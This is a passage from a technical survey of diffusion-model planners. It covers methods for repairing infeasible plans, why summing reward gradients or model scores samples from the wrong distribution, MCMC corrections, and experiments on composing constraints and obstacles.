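This average is called the restoration gap. The planner should return a plan that resembles the recordings almost unchanged, but it will tend to replace an impossible move with a possible one. In the large maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps than plans that didn't, and the restoration gap separated the two groups better than two measures borrowed from image generation. But a planner that has learned to cross a particular wall may leave that crossing in the plan, so the test is likely to miss the planner's most consistent errors.

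Lee and colleagues also prove that a suitable threshold keeps both false alarms and missed artefacts rare, provided that the score is at least Δ longer for artefacts than for normal plans. The required Δ is unrealistically large, so the case for the test depends on the experiments. For a plan of 256 steps with six numbers each and an error parameter of δ = 0.05, Δ must be at least 160/σ, where σ is the amount of added noise. With an exact score, an artefact would then have to lie at least 160σ from its clean estimate. If all entries are between −1 and 1, no two plans are more than 78 apart, so the condition fails whenever σ exceeds 0.49. Nine-tenths of the way through Diffuser's noise schedule, σ is about 6.

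Computing the gap during sampling would be slow, so Lee and colleagues train a second network, the gap predictor G, to estimate it from a noisy plan. The combined guide then follows

α(∇J − β∇G)

where β sets the weight of the gap. This raises the expected return and lowers the expected restoration gap at the same time. On two block-stacking tasks, it raised Diffuser's average score from 48.8 to 58.2.

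The gap predictor can be exploited too. In the large maze, increasing the planning budget made performance worse because the planner found infeasible plans with a low predicted gap. This is direct evidence of exploitation under gradient guidance, though the exploited function measures feasibility instead of reward. To counter it, Lee and colleagues compute how much each part of the plan contributes to the predicted gap, and penalise sharp changes in contribution from one part to the next. They reason that a real artefact usually involves a sequence of moves, so a prediction that depends on a single entry is suspect. The penalty improved results at every strength they tried, and raised the block-stacking average to 61.0.

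The same contributions help with debugging. In the mazes, they highlighted wall crossings and abrupt turns, and in block stacking, the moment the robot knocked over its tower.

### Letting plans vote

If only a few plans in a hundred are artefacts, an agent can protect itself by doing what most of the plans agree on. The Trajectory Aggregation Tree of Feng and colleagues works this way and needs no training:

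1. Sample plans from the current state, which forms the root of the tree.
2. Compare the next state of each plan with the states already in the tree. If one is similar enough, merge the two and add to its weight. Then compare the following state with that node's children, and so on.
3. Where a plan matches nothing in the tree, attach the rest of it as a new branch.
4. Move towards the child of the root with the most weight.
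5. Make that child the new root, discard the other branches and sample again.

Step 5 keeps the votes from old plans, so the tree accumulates evidence as the agent moves. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing an artefact falls towards zero as the number of plans n grows, if each plan is independently an artefact with probability ε below one half. Their formula is a normal approximation, so it isn't a true upper bound. For n = 5 and ε = 5/64 it gives 0.02%, whereas the exact chance that at least three of the five plans are artefacts is higher, though still small, at 0.4%.

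The vote relies on two assumptions, which matter more than its formula. The first is that good plans agree with one another. If 30% of plans cut through the same wall and the rest divide equally among three good routes, each good route gets only about 23% of the votes, so a plan through the wall is chosen. The second is that artefacts are a minority from every state, but the clustered failures in Lee and Choi's maze test suggest that this doesn't always hold. Where most plans share the same flaw, sampling more of them makes the vote more likely to choose a flawed plan.

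Voting saves time. On hopper-medium, Diffuser with the tree scored 79.6 and took 0.55 seconds per action, using 6 denoising steps and starting from earlier plans. Diffuser alone scored 74.3 and took 1.68 seconds per action, using 20 steps. With 4 steps, the score with the tree fell to 64.8.

### Projecting a plan towards recorded ones

Lee and Choi's repair, Local Manifold Approximation and Projection (LoMAP), acts during sampling. After each guided denoising step, it does the following:

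1. Compute the clean estimate of the noisy plan.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate, between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Add noise to these neighbours, to match the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the noisy neighbours vary, keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the variation.
5. Project the plan onto the subspace that these directions span, discarding the rest.

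Guo and colleagues' theorem assumes that all the data lie in one flat subspace. LoMAP fits a new subspace at each step from nearby recordings, so it can follow a curved manifold. It needs no extra training, but it must search the recordings while the agent is planning. Lee and Choi reduce the computation by using an approximate search and by projecting only in the middle and later stages of denoising, which they found could also improve the results.

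In the large-maze test, LoMAP lowered the share of failed pairs from 50% to 35% with 10 plans per pair, and from 66% to 38% with 30. Its failure rate rose only slightly when the number of plans tripled, which suggests that LoMAP removes occasional crossings but that crossings remain common in about a third of the pairs. Lee and Choi also tried a gradient that penalises closeness to the walls. It did little better than plain Diffuser, with 49% of pairs failing with 10 plans and 61% with 30.

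Scores improved most on AntMaze, where Lee and Choi did tune a guide scale. LoMAP raised Diffuser's average from 13.3 to 34.2, while restoration-gap guidance reached 18.2. They also applied LoMAP to a hierarchical planner, in which one diffusion model proposes subgoals and another plans the short stretches between them. Its average rose from 55.3 to 86.7. Without LoMAP, many of the proposed routes ran through the maze walls, which no short-range planner can follow.

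The table sets the three repairs beside Diffuser's published scores.

| Planner | Maze2D, fixed goal | Maze2D, changing goal | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 119.5 | 129.4 | 77.5 |
| Restoration-gap guidance with the penalty | 128.5 | 136.4 | 81.6 |
| Trajectory Aggregation Tree | 126.2 | 136.2 | 81.3 |
| LoMAP | 136.3 | 138.9 | 82.8 |

All three methods improve the maze scores. Diffuser follows no reward gradient in the mazes, so much of the methods' value lies in repairing errors that the planner makes even without steering. The locomotion gains are less certain. Lee and Choi copied Diffuser's locomotion scores from the original paper but chose LoMAP's guide scale from six values and its number of neighbours from three values, so some of the gain may come from tuning. About 40% of LoMAP's total improvement comes from one dataset, hopper-medium, where the score rose from 74.3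 to 93.7.

The projection may also help by reducing the noise in the plan, regardless of the manifold. A plan in AntMaze has 64 steps of 37 numbers, or 2,368 entries, and the projection keeps at most 20 directions. Since the noise in the plan is independent of the noise in its neighbours, the projection the algorithm prescribes would remove about 90% of the noise's length. Sampling with less noise tends to give more typical plans on its own. Reducing the noise by the same amount without using any neighbours would separate this effect from the manifold's.

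### Alternating with a dynamics model

The restoration gap, the tree and LoMAP all judge whether a plan is familiar. Balim and colleagues check instead whether its actions would lead to its states. Their system, MPDiffuser, trains two diffusion models. The planner generates states and actions together, and the dynamics model generates only the states, given the actions. Each denoising step has two parts:

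1. The dynamics model takes the noisy states and actions and denoises the states, bringing them closer to what the actions would cause.
2. The planner takes these updated states and denoises the states and actions together, bringing the plan back towards the task.

A ranker can then choose among several finished plans. Balim and colleagues steer both models with classifier-free guidance, so their results show how well the method corrects the planner's errors. The results don't establish whether it can also correct errors caused by a reward gradient.

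On the pendulum, sampling more plans no longer hurt performance once the dynamics model was added. Success stayed between 91% and 93% as the number of plans rose from 8 to 64, whereas the planner alone fell to 66%. On the locomotion tasks, the average rose from 82.7 for the planner alone to 84.9 with the dynamics model, and to 85.1 when the ranker was added too. In Kitchen, the same additions raised the average from 57.2 to 67.0 and then to 70.4.

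The method runs a second network at every denoising step, which doubles the computing time. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Balim and colleagues gave the planner twice as many steps. It then averaged 68.8 on the medium-replay datasets, about the same as before, while the alternating method averaged 74.4 at almost equal time per action (0.58 seconds). They also tried adding the two models' scores and denoising once. This averaged 98.2 on Hopper, compared with 102.4 for alternation. They attribute the difference to interference between updates of different sizes.

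Using a dynamics model only to filter finished plans is less effective than using it during sampling, as MPDiffuser does. In a simulated block-picking task, a filtering method's planned states matched the executed ones about as closely as MPDiffuser's did, but it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 75% for MPDiffuser. A dynamics model used during sampling can correct some of the bad plans that a filter could only reject.

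### Do the repairs rule out good new plans?

An unfamiliar plan may be an artefact or a better way to do the task, and a method that rewards familiarity can't be used to distinguish the two. Voting favours common plans by design. This may be why, in the tree-guided planner's experiments, merging similar plans did worse than selection on the gold and four-goal tasks, where good plans are rare.

The prior itself already holds plans back. Guo and colleagues analysed repeated guidance with a concave reward and a linear score, which amounts to treating the data as Gaussian with mean m and covariance S. They proved that the average sample converges to the plan in the data's subspace that maximises

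J(τ) − (λ/2)(τ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (τ − m)

The second term penalises distance from the average recording, most heavily in directions where the recordings vary little. The proof requires λ > L, where L is a bound on how sharply the reward curves. For data with mean 0 and variance 1 and the reward J = −(L/2)(x − a)², the average sample then stops at aL/(L + λ), less than halfway from the data mean to the reward's maximum at a.

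Guo and colleagues conclude that guidance alone can't reach the global optimum, and they recommend fine-tuning the model on its own steered samples. But their theorem shows only where guidance converges when λ exceeds L, not that stronger guidance must fall short. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's Gaussian example, the average sample reaches the best point when αs² is about 0.85 and overshoots it at larger values. The prior makes it harder to move towards unusual plans, but prevents it only in directions in which the recordings don't vary at all.

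LoMAP is more restrictive because the projected plan has to be a combination of a few neighbours. Lee and Choi acknowledge that this may limit new behaviour. The restriction doesn't appear to prevent stitching in the mazes, where the score in the large maze rose from 123.0 to 151.9. They also used a second form of guidance to push plans towards rarely travelled parts of a maze. This uncovered shortcuts that Diffuser had missed but also produced wall crossings. LoMAP removed crossings while keeping the new routes. They show these results only in pictures of sampled paths, without counts.

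In principle, a dynamics model leaves more room for new plans, because only the individual transitions have to resemble its training data. It can also learn from data that would make a planner worse. In the block task, Balim and colleagues trained the planner on 1,000 expert demonstrations and gave the dynamics model up to 10,000 extra trajectories of random actions. Success rose from 75% to 86%, but not steadily. It was 81% with 2,000 extra trajectories and 78% with 6,000.

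The dynamics model can still reject good plans if they are unlike anything in its training data. Balim and colleagues paired a planner trained on medium-expert data with a dynamics model trained on medium-replay data, which lacks fast expert movement. The score on Hopper was 70.3, compared with 109.9 when both models were trained on medium-expert data and 98.2 when both were trained on medium-replay data. On HalfCheetah, the score fell from 96.9 to 49.0. The dynamics model apparently pulled expert plans back towards the slower movement in its training data. In the block task, the dynamics model was trained on the expert demonstrations as well as the random actions, so its training data already included the movements the planner would propose.

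## What does adding the gradients of several rewards sample from?

Adding the gradients of several rewards is meant to sample from the prior tilted by the sum of the rewards, but the sampler generally draws from a different distribution. Summing the rewards also lets a plan make up for failing one by doing very well on another, so even an exact sampler often returns plans that fail one of the rewards. Adding the scores of separately trained models causes the same problem, more severely.

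Janner and colleagues list composition among Diffuser's advantages: a planner can pursue several rewards at once by "adding together their gradients". For finished plans, the algebra supports this. If J₁ and J₂ already include their guide scales, then

p(τ) exp(J₁(τ)) exp(J₂(τ)) = p(τ) exp(J₁(τ) + J₂(τ))

Tilting the prior by one reward and then by the other gives the same distribution as tilting it once by their sum. But the sampler applies the gradients to noisy plans, so this equivalence isn't enough to show that adding the gradients samples from that distribution.

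### Two rewards at a noisy plan

Write X = exp(J₁) and Y = exp(J₂), and take all averages over the clean plans that could lie behind a noisy one. By the earlier formula, the exact guide for both rewards is log E[XY], while the two separate exact guides add up to log E[X] + log E[Y]. The difference is

log( E[XY] / (E[X] E[Y]) )

This difference is zero if X and Y are uncorrelated. If the plans that do well on one reward do badly on the other, E[XY] is smaller than E[X] E[Y], and the sum of the separate guides is too high. The errors arise at intermediate noise levels, because the difference is almost constant at pure noise, where it has no effect on the gradient, and vanishes once only one clean plan remains possible.

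Suppose a noisy plan can become either a plan with rewards (3, 0) or one with rewards (0, 3). Both total 3, so the exact joint guide is 3 everywhere and its gradient is zero. The separate exact guides also add up to 3 once the outcome is settled, but they add up to 4.7 when both outcomes are equally likely. Adding their gradients therefore steers the sampler towards noisy plans that could still get either reward, even though no finished plan gets both.

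Guides trained by squared error don't have this problem, because an average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

E[J₁] + E[J₂] = E[J₁ + J₂]

The sum of two ideal return predictors trained separately equals one ideal predictor trained on the total return. The same holds for rewards evaluated on the clean estimate. Adding the gradients therefore creates no new error in Diffuser, but the existing error remains because the average total reward is still the wrong quantity to follow.

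Under the same assumptions, the earlier formula for two possible outcomes gives the size of both errors. In each row below, the first plan has a prior probability of 10%, and the other columns give the probability that the sampler picks that plan.

| First plan, against the alternative | Tilted distribution | Sum of separate exact guides | Sum of squared-error guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), against (0, 3) | 10% | 31% | 10% |
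| (2, 2), against (3, 0) | 23% | 32% | 21% |
| (2, 2), against (0, 0) | 86% | 77% | 55% |

Neither kind of sum is reliable. The squared-error guides do well in the first two rows because the totals are equal or nearly equal, and badly in the third, where the totals differ by 4. An engineer learning an exact guide with contrastive energy prediction should train it on the total reward, because adding a separate exact guide for each reward brings back an error the method was meant to remove. However, every new combination of rewards then needs its own guide.

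### A sum is a trade-off

Even with exact sampling, adding rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. The table shows how often an exact sampler picks each of four plans that are equally likely under the prior.

| Rewards of the plan | Rewards as given | Both rewards doubled | Only the first doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 21% | 11% | 49% |
| (0, 3) | 21% | 11% | 2% |
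| (2, 2) | 57% | 79% | 49% |
| (0, 0) | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

The sampler picks the balanced plan, which scores on both rewards, 57% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, it picks a plan that scores zero on one of them. Doubling both rewards makes it pick the balanced plan more often, but only because that plan has the highest total reward. If the balanced plan's rewards were (1, 1), the sampler would pick it 15% of the time, and doubling both rewards would lower this to 6%.

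The product would act as a logical "and" only if each factor were zero for every plan that fails its requirement, so that one failure made the product zero. The exponential of a finite reward is never zero, so a high enough J₁ can outweigh any shortfall in J₂. One alternative is to steer by the smaller of the two rewards, min(J₁, J₂). Exact sampling would then pick the (2, 2) plan 71% of the time, or 48% if that plan scored (1, 1) instead. Doubling the rewards would raise both figures. But only the lower reward supplies a gradient at any moment, so the steering direction can change abruptly when the other reward becomes the lower one.

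Units matter more with two rewards than with one. The guide scale can undo a change of units in a single reward, but changing the units of only one of two rewards changes which plans are most likely. In the last column of the table, doubling only the first reward more than doubles the share of the plan that ignores the second. Adding a speed in metres per second to a distance in centimetres therefore already sets a trade-off between them. Rescaling both gradients to the same length removes the dependence on units, but the rescaled sum is generally not the gradient of any reward, so it no longer defines a target tilted distribution.

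Two gradients of equal length and opposite direction also cancel, so the sampler takes an unsteered step even though both guides are on. The total shift is zero, as it would be with the guides off, but recording the two shifts separately reveals the cancellation.

Cancellation can also give a bad plan the highest total reward. In the pillar example, suppose one reward favours the route on the right, J₁ = −(x − 1)², and the other favours the route on the left, J₂ = −(x + 1)². Each recorded route has a total of −4, so the exact guide doesn't push either way. But on a clean estimate x̂, the total is −2x̂² − 2, which is highest at the pillar. Apart from the constant, this is twice the penalty on distance from the centre line that steered plans into the pillar earlier.

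### Adding the scores of separately trained models

An engineer may also want to combine two diffusion models, such as one trained to drive smoothly and one trained to follow a particular route. The natural target is the product of their densities, q₁(τ) q₂(τ), which is high only for plans where both densities are high. The score of a product is the sum of the scores, so the obvious method is to add the two networks' scores and run the usual sampler.

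*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explained why this fails. Sampling from the product requires the score of the product after noise has been added to it. The summed score is instead the score of the product of two densities that were noised separately. Noising and multiplying don't commute, for the same reason that E[XY] generally differs from E[X] E[Y].

Two copies of the same model show the effect. If both are Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance ½. The correct score for a noisy sample x is −x / (1 − aᵢ²/2), which grows from −x at pure noise to −2x at the end. The summed score is always −2x, so it is twice as strong as it should be at the start and correct only at the end. A sampler that adds fresh noise in small steps then produces a variance of ⅓ instead of ½, while the deterministic sampler shrinks almost every sample to 0.

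Trojan, Fearnhead and Nemeth (2024), in *Diffusion Generative Modelling for Divide-and-Conquer MCMC*, worked out the general Gaussian case. With S models of equal variance, summing the scores makes the variance of the added noise too small by a factor of S. With unequal variances, the mean is usually wrong too. For example, suppose one model has mean 0 and variance 1 and the other has mean 2 and variance 0.1. At aᵢ = 0.6 and σᵢ = 0.8, the summed score belongs to a distribution centred at 0.72 instead of the correct 1.09. The summed score becomes accurate as the noise disappears, but by then the sampler has accumulated errors it can't undo.

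Averaging the scores instead of adding them is gentler but still inexact. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, proved that for Gaussians centred at zero, the averaged score is correct at intermediate noise levels only if all the models are identical. They point out that classifier-free guidance combines scores in the same way, so it doesn't sample from the sharpened distribution usually used to justify it. They regard guidance as a heuristic that comes close to doing so.

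### Counting the shared recordings twice

Two planners trained on similar recordings each contain the same prior. If q₁ is proportional to p exp(J₁) and q₂ to p exp(J₂), their product is

p(τ)² exp(J₁(τ) + J₂(τ))

so the prior counts twice. In the earlier example, a rare plan had a prior probability of 1% and a reward of 5, and the tilted distribution picked it about 60% of the time. If two models each encode half of that reward, their product picks the plan only 1.5% of the time.

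The remedy is to subtract the score of the shared, unconditioned model. Du and colleagues combine c conditions y₁ to y_c on one model with

log p(x) + Σₖ [log p(x | yₖ) − log p(x)]

which keeps a single copy of the prior. Trojan and colleagues avoid the problem before training. They split a dataset among S machines and raise the prior to the power 1/S on each, so that the product contains it exactly once. Neither remedy makes noising and multiplying commute, so the sampler still needs a correction.

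### Correcting the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample from a density by making many random moves that, when exact, leave that density unchanged. They suit composed models because the summed score, though wrong for the ordinary sampler, is exactly right for the product of the noised densities. Du and colleagues treat these products as a series of stepping stones that ends at the wanted product:

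1. Start from pure noise.
2. At the current noise level, compute the summed score s at the sample x.
3. Move x to x + δs + √(2δ) z, where δ is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. This is called a Langevin step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then continue at the next lower noise level.

The intermediate densities only have to change gradually enough for the samples to follow them, and don't have to match any noising process. Du and colleagues note that the same argument covers guidance, so a planner could also use this method to correct summed reward guides, provided the guides equal the true rewards at zero noise.

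The method is easy to add to existing code, because repeating an ordinary denoising step at a fixed noise level becomes a Langevin step once the injected noise is multiplied by √2. Du and colleagues suggest that one can also leave the noise unscaled and sample at a temperature of 1/√2. By the usual definition that temperature would be ½, which means sampling from the square of the intended density. For a Gaussian, this halves the variance. They also had to stop their code from clipping intermediate samples to the range from −1 to 1, because clipping had caused images with uniform textures.

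A Langevin step is exact only when δ is tiny. A Metropolis correction allows larger steps by accepting or rejecting each move according to how much it changes the density. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes better use of such moves by giving the sample a momentum and following it for several steps before accepting or rejecting the result. However, an ordinary diffusion model supplies a score but no density. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks to output an energy, which gives both but doubles the memory and computation. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary model and estimates the change in log-density by adding up the score along the path from the old sample to the proposed one. HMC has already computed the scores needed for this estimate.

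### The test with eight modes

Du and colleagues tested the samplers on a product of two simple distributions in the plane. One is a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, or modes, 0.5 from the centre. (The paper gives each a standard deviation of 0.3, probably a misprint for 0.03, since neighbouring modes are only 0.38 apart.) The other is uniform over a narrow vertical strip that covers two of the modes, so a correct sampler should draw nearly all its points from those two. Sjöberg and colleagues repeated the test ten times with newly trained models.

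| Sampler | Log-likelihood, Du and colleagues (higher is better) | Negative log-likelihood, Sjöberg and colleagues (lower is better) | Wasserstein distance, Sjöberg and colleagues (lower is better) | Time, Sjöberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising | −6.47 | 8.15 | 5.80 | 0.11 s |
| Langevin, uncorrected | 1.79 | 7.57 | 4.44 | 0.93 s |
| HMC, uncorrected | 2.40 | 5.77 | 3.39 | 1.19 s |
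| HMC with Metropolis correction | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.94 | 1.48 s |

The corrected HMC result in the first column comes from an energy model, and all the other results come from ordinary score models. Both teams rank the methods in the same order, which is good evidence that ordinary denoising fails on this product and that corrected HMC does best. They disagree about plain Langevin steps, the remedy that takes the least compute, which recovered most of the likelihood in the first experiment and little of it in the second. The two likelihood scales don't match, even though Sjöberg and colleagues started from the original code, so likelihoods can only be compared within a column.

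Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Du and colleagues gave ordinary denoising enough extra steps to match the computation used by MCMC, its log-likelihood rose only to −2.92. But Du and colleagues say the corrections take up to five times as much computation as ordinary sampling, and in the newer test even the fastest corrected version took 13 times as long. That may be too slow for a planner that replans after every action.

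On images, it is less clear that MCMC repairs composition in particular. Du and colleagues trained a model on pictures of one to five cubes, conditioned on the position of one cube, and then combined several such conditions. With five positions, HMC raised the share of pictures with every cube in place from 51.0% to 72.7% on the same energy model. With one position, it raised the share from 71.0% to 91.6%, almost the same gain, even though the formula then reduces to a single conditional model with nothing to compose. Most of the benefit may therefore come from better sampling in general.

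The evidence on classifier guidance, which is also a product, is mixed too. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Du and colleagues report that HMC with an energy model raised the share of images showing the right object from 19% to 95%. Sjöberg and colleagues, using a widely available pre-trained model, found no gain in accuracy (50.0% before and 49.9% after), though the images became more realistic.

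MCMC has two further weaknesses. Du and colleagues show that their method fails when the models have no plausible samples in common, because the product of the models then has almost no probability anywhere. Small moves also rarely cross between separate groups of plans at low noise, so the sampler has to get the proportion of plans in each group right earlier. This can work when the noise decreases slowly. Trojan and colleagues recovered the weights of a distribution with six modes by using 300 noise levels with one HMC step at each, but that problem had only three dimensions.

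### Weighting the samples

The weighted particles described earlier can replace the repeated moves. The sampler denoises them with the summed score, and their weights correct for the departure from the intended densities. For two models and a small denoising step that injects noise of variance Σⁱ, the log-weight changes by about

Σⁱ s₁ · s₂

plus a constant that is the same for every sample. The weight grows where the two scores point in similar directions and shrinks where they oppose each other. In the example with two identical Gaussians, s₁ · s₂ is x², so samples far from the centre gain weight, which restores the variance from ⅓ to ½. Resampling by these weights reduces variety here too.

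Weights of this kind follow the Feynman–Kac equation. Razafindralambo and colleagues name *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) as a method that uses the equation to get closer to the true target. For reward guides, the earlier particle method already covers several rewards, where G is the sum of the guides and αJ is the total reward.

### When composition is exact

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, asked what a composition should achieve. A product of two models is zero wherever either model is zero, so it can generate only what both models can already generate. If one planner's plans fetch only a cup and another's fetch only a plate, a plan that fetches both has zero probability under each. Subtracting the score of a shared model doesn't help if that model's training data never shows both tasks done together.

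They propose a different goal, called projective composition. The engineer chooses which aspect of each model to keep, and the composed distribution has to match each model in the aspect chosen for it. For images of objects, the aspect could be the region around one location. The composed distribution can then contain images with several objects, even if each model has only produced images with one.

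Bradley and colleagues prove that adding scores achieves this when each model differs from a common background only in its own set of entries, and these sets are independent of one another and of the rest. The combined score is

s_b + Σₖ (sₖ − s_b)

where s_b is the background's score. Each difference sₖ − s_b is then non-zero only in the entries that belong to model k, so the models can't interfere. Because the noise acts on every entry separately, this remains true at all noise levels, and the ordinary sampler works without MCMC.

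In their experiments, the results depended heavily on the choice of background. They trained models that each place one object at a fixed location and tried to combine up to nine of them. With an empty scene as the background, the method placed several objects correctly but got worse as the number grew. With the average over all locations as the background, which is the shared model normally subtracted, composition failed completely and often produced no objects. In a third test, each model's images also contained up to four other objects at random locations. Subtracting a background of one to five random objects then worked even for more than five objects, though with artefacts at large numbers.

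A test with coloured objects supports this explanation. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the image's blue channel. They combined well with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel resembles the background's, but failed with red, green, brown and grey ones.

Separate reward guides add exactly under the same condition. If J₁ and J₂ depend on parts of the plan that are independent under the prior, X and Y are independent given the noisy plan, so the logarithm of E[XY] / (E[X] E[Y]) is zero. This would hold for a plan for two robots that never interact, but not for speed and energy use in a single walking body, because both depend on the same joints.

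An engineer can sometimes create the independence by using inpainting to fix the complete state at the middle of a plan, if one reward concerns only the first half and the other only the second. When the recorded behaviour after that state depends on the past only through the state itself, fixing the state makes the two halves independent, and adding the exact guides for the two rewards introduces no error.

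## Do combined rewards produce the combined behaviour in experiments?

Combined conditions often produce the combined behaviour if at least one plan can satisfy all of them. But most of the evidence comes from planners that add the noise predictions of conditional models, not the gradients of separate rewards. There is little evidence for added reward gradients. Diffuser's experiments don't measure what the combination contributes, and newer work on conflicting rewards replaces part of the sum with a trained correction.

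### Diffuser's two guides

Janner and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that rewards can be composed. The first is a picture, without measurements, of plans for a reward that was not used in Diffuser's training. The second is a block-stacking experiment with a simulated robot arm. They trained one planner on 10,000 demonstrations and used it for three tasks. Without steering, it scored 58.7 at building the tallest possible tower, where 100 is a perfect stack. With two guides, it scored 45.6 at stacking the blocks in a given order and 58.9 at matching a given arrangement.

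To put block A on block B, the first guide uses a classifier that recognises states in which A rests on B. The second rewards contact between the arm and A during the first 64 of the plan's 128 time steps:

J_contact(τ) = −Σ (c_t − 1)²

Here c_t is the entry of the plan that records contact, with 1 meaning that the arm touches the block. (The paper prints this sum as the factor h that multiplies the prior. Such a factor can't be negative, so the sum must be its logarithm.)

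The combined guides clearly affect what the arm builds. Four blocks stacked in random order would match a given order only one time in 24, although the score may give credit for partly correct towers. CQL, which scored 24.4 at free stacking, scored zero on the other two tasks.

Janner and colleagues report no run with only one guide, so we can't tell how much of this comes from combining them. The unsteered score can't be the baseline because it comes from a different task. Measuring the gain would require running the same task with neither guide, with each guide alone, and with both. The two guides also support each other, because the arm has to touch A before it can place A on B, so even a large gain would be weak evidence about rewards that conflict.

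### Conditions learned one at a time

Ajay and colleagues tested composition more directly. They trained the Decision Diffuser on plans labelled with one condition each, such as a constraint or a way of running. At test time, it combines several conditions y₁ to y_n by adding their effects on the predicted noise:

ε̂ = ε(τⁱ, ∅) + ω Σₖ [ε(τⁱ, yₖ) − ε(τⁱ, ∅)]

This formula keeps a single copy of the prior, but it is exact only under the independence conditions described earlier. The sampler also deliberately departs from it by using ω between 1.2 and 1.8 and half the usual noise variance.

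In the simplest test, a robot moves in a plane. Some of the 1,000 training paths end inside a circle of radius 1, and the others end outside a circle of radius 0.7. The planner satisfied each constraint alone every time. When given both, it ended in the ring between the circles 91.3% of the time. If the recorded endpoints were spread evenly over the larger circle, 51% would lie in the ring, so the second constraint has a real effect. The success rate is still about nine percentage points lower than for either constraint alone, even though the two are easy to satisfy together.

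The second test used Diffuser's block environment, with constraints such as "block i is higher than block j". The combined task required i to be above j and j to be above k.

| Task | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser, one constraint | Decision Diffuser, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 45.6 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Rearrangement | 58.9 | 62.7 | 67.2 |

Adding constraints didn't lower the success rate. The apparent gains of 2.3 and 4.5 points are within about one standard error of the difference. Ajay and colleagues didn't run Diffuser on several constraints, so the table doesn't show how their way of combining conditions compares to adding reward gradients together.

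The stacking result is weaker evidence of new behaviour than it seems. Ajay and colleagues write that each demonstration satisfied one constraint and that they provided no demonstrations of the combinations. But their appendix describes demonstrations of complete four-block towers, and every such tower satisfies six height constraints and contains four chains of three blocks. The towers were therefore probably not new to the planner, though the combination of labels was. Rearrangement is the better test, because some targets require two separate towers.

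For the third test, Ajay and colleagues recorded 2,500 runs of a simulated four-legged robot in each of three gaits: bounding, pacing and trotting. They then asked for two gaits at once and had a classifier label every time step of 1,000 new runs. With bounding alone, it labelled 98.2% of the steps as bounding, and with pacing alone, 97.7% as pacing. With both conditions, the split was 60.1% bounding and 38.5% pacing, according to their table. (Their text swaps the two figures.)

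A strict "and" would require a stride that is a bound and a pace at once. The robot instead switched between the gaits, as Ajay and colleagues wanted, but the engineer can't use the formula to control when the robot switches. The classifier also had to label every step as one of the three gaits, so these shares don't measure how well the robot ran.

Ajay and colleagues also tried a simpler way of combining gaits, in which they added the two gait labels and gave the network the result as a single condition. This produced no recognisable gait, because no such label appeared in training. Adding the network's predictions avoids this problem, since each prediction uses a label that did.

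Their planner can also subtract a condition to express "not". They demonstrate this by asking for "block i above block j" and not "block j above block i". The second requirement follows from the first, so the example can't show that subtraction works. They report incoherent behaviour when no plan can satisfy all the conditions. They show this in videos but don't count how often it occurs.

### Adding obstacles

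Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) report the most thorough measurements in *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*. Their planner learns an energy for whole paths, which is low when a path reaches the goal without hitting a given set of obstacles, and uses the gradient of this energy as the noise prediction. To handle six obstacles with a model trained on four, they apply the model to two overlapping sets, such as obstacles 1 to 4 and obstacles 3 to 6, and add the gradients. They split the obstacles at random and saw no sign that the choice of split mattered.

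They compared this with giving all the obstacles at once to one model that had trained on fewer. For the maze, they also trained a model directly on the larger numbers of obstacles. Each success rate below covers 100 new environments, each with 20 start-goal pairs.

| Task | Obstacles in training | Obstacles in the test | All obstacles given to one model | Added gradients | Model trained on the larger numbers |
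|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 6 | 7 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Point in a maze | 6 | 10 | 85.2% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Point in a maze | 6 | 12 | 64.0% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| One robot arm | 4 | 5 | 92.7% | 97.0% | – |
| One robot arm | 4 | 7 | 82.8% | 93.4% | – |
| Two robot arms | 5 | 6 | 91.7% | 97.3% | – |
| Two robot arms | 5 | 9 | 58.1% | 87.8% | – |

With twelve obstacles in the maze, adding gradients scored within 1.2 points of training on the full problem and 33 points above the model that received all the obstacles at once. The success rate for two arms fell from 97.7% with the original five obstacles to 87.8% with nine. Two sets are enough to cover every case in the table, so the experiment varies the number of obstacles much more than the number of gradients added.

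These rates depend on selection as well as composition. For each problem, the planner generates 20 candidate paths and uses a collision check to choose one that succeeds. If the candidates succeed independently, a 97% success rate requires only about 16% of them to avoid the obstacles. In the maze, the average number of collision checks rose from 97 with six obstacles to 393 with twelve, which suggests that the planner was rejecting more candidates. For the robot arms, the planner can also repair a colliding path by adding a little noise to it, denoising it again and replacing the sections that collided. All the methods in the maze comparison used the same selection step, so selection alone doesn't explain the advantage of adding gradients.

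Luo and colleagues also combined models trained on different kinds of obstacle. When one model handled six small blocks and another handled three large ones, the planner succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a model trained on such mixtures. When they combined a model for fixed obstacles with one for a moving obstacle, the planner succeeded 96.6% or 97.5% of the time, depending on the size of the fixed obstacles. Planning then took about 4.3 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for the moving obstacle alone. Computation grows in proportion to the number of models, but that alone would not explain such a large increase.

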